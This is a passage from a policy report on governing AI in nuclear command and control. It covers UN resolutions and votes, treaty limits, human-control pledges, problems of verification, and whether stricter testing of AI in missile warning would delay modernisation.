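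The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States voted against it (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly's vote was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). The broadest promise therefore comes from countries that have no nuclear weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, also finds that rivalry and the divide between nuclear-armed countries and the rest limit the resolution.

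On December 4, 2026, at the first review conference of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, the treaty's 75 members called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the meeting, according to an Associated Press report carried by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The treaty binds only countries that have joined it.

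The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, but it dates from 1968 and has no rules on software in command systems. Before the treaty's 2026 review, Austria and other countries submitted a paper warning of "error and fast-tracked escalation". Su and colleagues report that another group, the Stockholm Initiative, listed design flaws, biased data and deliberate misuse among the dangers. These papers state positions but create no duties. Review conferences adopt their conclusions by consensus, so any member can block wording on AI. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

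Some countries without nuclear weapons have their own reasons to dislike promises of human control. An early draft of a 2023 American declaration on military AI included the same words about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear countries feared that promising to keep people in control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

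Russia's military has given a more practical reason for keeping people in charge. In December 2024 the commander of its land-based nuclear missiles said that replacing human decision-makers with AI was "currently impractical", because the military had not yet fully studied the AI it was introducing for routine tasks. His statement leaves open what Russia might do once those studies are complete.

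### What launch rules leave out

A government could keep every promise about launch decisions and still attack because of an AI error. A learned model might misread sunlight on cloud as a group of missiles. A second program might combine the false track with intelligence reports, and a language model might turn the result into a short briefing. If the president believed the briefing and ordered an attack, the government would still have complied with the Biden–Xi statement and with the policy in American law, because a person made the decision and people carried it out.

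The 2022 pledge should cover this case, since all three programs helped to inform the decision. But it requires "control and involvement" without specifying how much. An officer who had ten seconds to approve the briefing would count as involved, as would one who spent an hour checking it against the radar data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that anyone can define meaningful human control when leaders rely on AI assessments, or when events move so fast that leaders must rely on them.

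The Pentagon is pursuing the uses of AI that launch rules don't cover. Agahi reports that its Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for military use, plans to combine satellite, radar and other data and find connections analysts might miss. Shanahan considers automated launch relatively easy to prohibit, but expects AI to spread into systems next to nuclear command whatever governments do about launch.

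Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. For missile warning, these safeguards would have to be specific enough for crews to follow and auditors to check. They might, for example, require that crews see the original radar and infrared tracks as well as the combined picture, or that at least one of the two sensor reports reach them without passing through a learned model. They might also set a minimum period of shadow running after each update.

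### Can anyone verify the rules?

Many people doubt that limits on AI in nuclear command could ever be verified. Satellite photographs can show a missile silo but not whether the software in a bunker uses machine learning. An inspector who examined the software would not know whether it was changed the next day. Governments are also unlikely to allow such inspections, because they would reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that countries may have no means of verifying human control over one another's weapons.

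The usual methods of nuclear inspection do not transfer easily to AI. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can weigh uranium and seal the containers, but anyone can copy software in seconds. Participants in the February 2026 meeting also pointed out that private companies do most AI research, whereas governments developed and still control nuclear weapons.

Promises that nobody can check may do little to reassure a rival. Shanahan warns that the belief that a country is handing nuclear decisions to machines could be destabilising, even if it is wrong.

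Verification matters less for rules that a country has good reasons to follow whether or not others do. If the United States agreed to limit its warheads and Russia secretly built more, Russia might gain an advantage. But if the United States tests its warning software properly and Russia does not, the United States still has fewer false alarms of its own. It would be in more danger from Russian mistakes, but lowering its own standards would not reduce that danger.

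National auditors with security clearances could check compliance with such rules without showing anything to foreigners. One simple check would use a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file changes even slightly. Auditors could record the hash of the approved software and regularly compare it with the hash of the software in use. This would expose an unapproved update, but the auditors would need access to the real computers. It would not help a foreign government that had to trust whatever hash the other side sent.

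Countries can observe one another's behaviour more easily than their software. Su and colleagues suggest building on the 1972 agreement that set rules for encounters at sea between US and Soviet ships and aircraft. Each crew could see whether the other kept its distance. A modern version could limit how closely uncrewed vessels follow missile submarines, whatever software steers them. Such a limit would address the fear of losing submarines to AI tracking, but it would not address the danger of a false warning.

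Talks could at least establish what each government means by its promises. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the first UN meeting devoted to military AI, an "informal exchange", took place in Geneva in June 2026. The United Nations reported that the resolution that led to the meeting passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed. The American delegation said the resolution risked starting down "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". That objection concerned military AI in general, but the United States also voted against the nuclear resolution.

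### Would rules delay modernisation?

Commanders can reasonably worry that long tests would keep old equipment in service. Old computers break down, and engineers may no longer be able to get parts. If an AI system would prevent false alarms, longer testing also delays that benefit.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how sure commanders are that the new system is better. Suppose the existing system has a serious fault once every five years. If the AI version would have one every 20 years, waiting a year to install it adds 0.15 expected faults. But if the AI version had one every two years, installing it a year too early would add 0.3. With these figures, commanders would need to be at least two-thirds sure that the AI version was better before it made sense to skip the year of testing. Since a false alarm could start a war, they might also want to avoid a system whose failures they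 understood poorly, even if its expected failure rate was slightly lower.

Most of the modernisation does not have to wait for stricter AI tests. The Pentagon can replace a radar, a satellite link or a computer without adding a learned model. The delays in the new satellites' ground systems have come from ordinary software and engineering problems, not from international rules on AI. Stricter tests would apply mainly to the few uses in which people have only minutes to correct an error, while maintenance and research tools could go ahead after ordinary checks.

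Some slowness is also useful in itself. One participant in the February meeting argued that the time diplomats and officers take to talk to their counterparts can help calm a crisis. The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, by contrast, treats speed as an advantage almost everywhere.

The military could also install AI during modernisation and run it in shadow mode from the first day. New equipment would enter service with conventional software controlling it, while the AI built up a performance record on live data. Commanders could then give the AI a limited role, such as marking doubtful tracks, and extend that role only if its record justified it. This would postpone some of the benefits of AI, but not the replacement of old computers.
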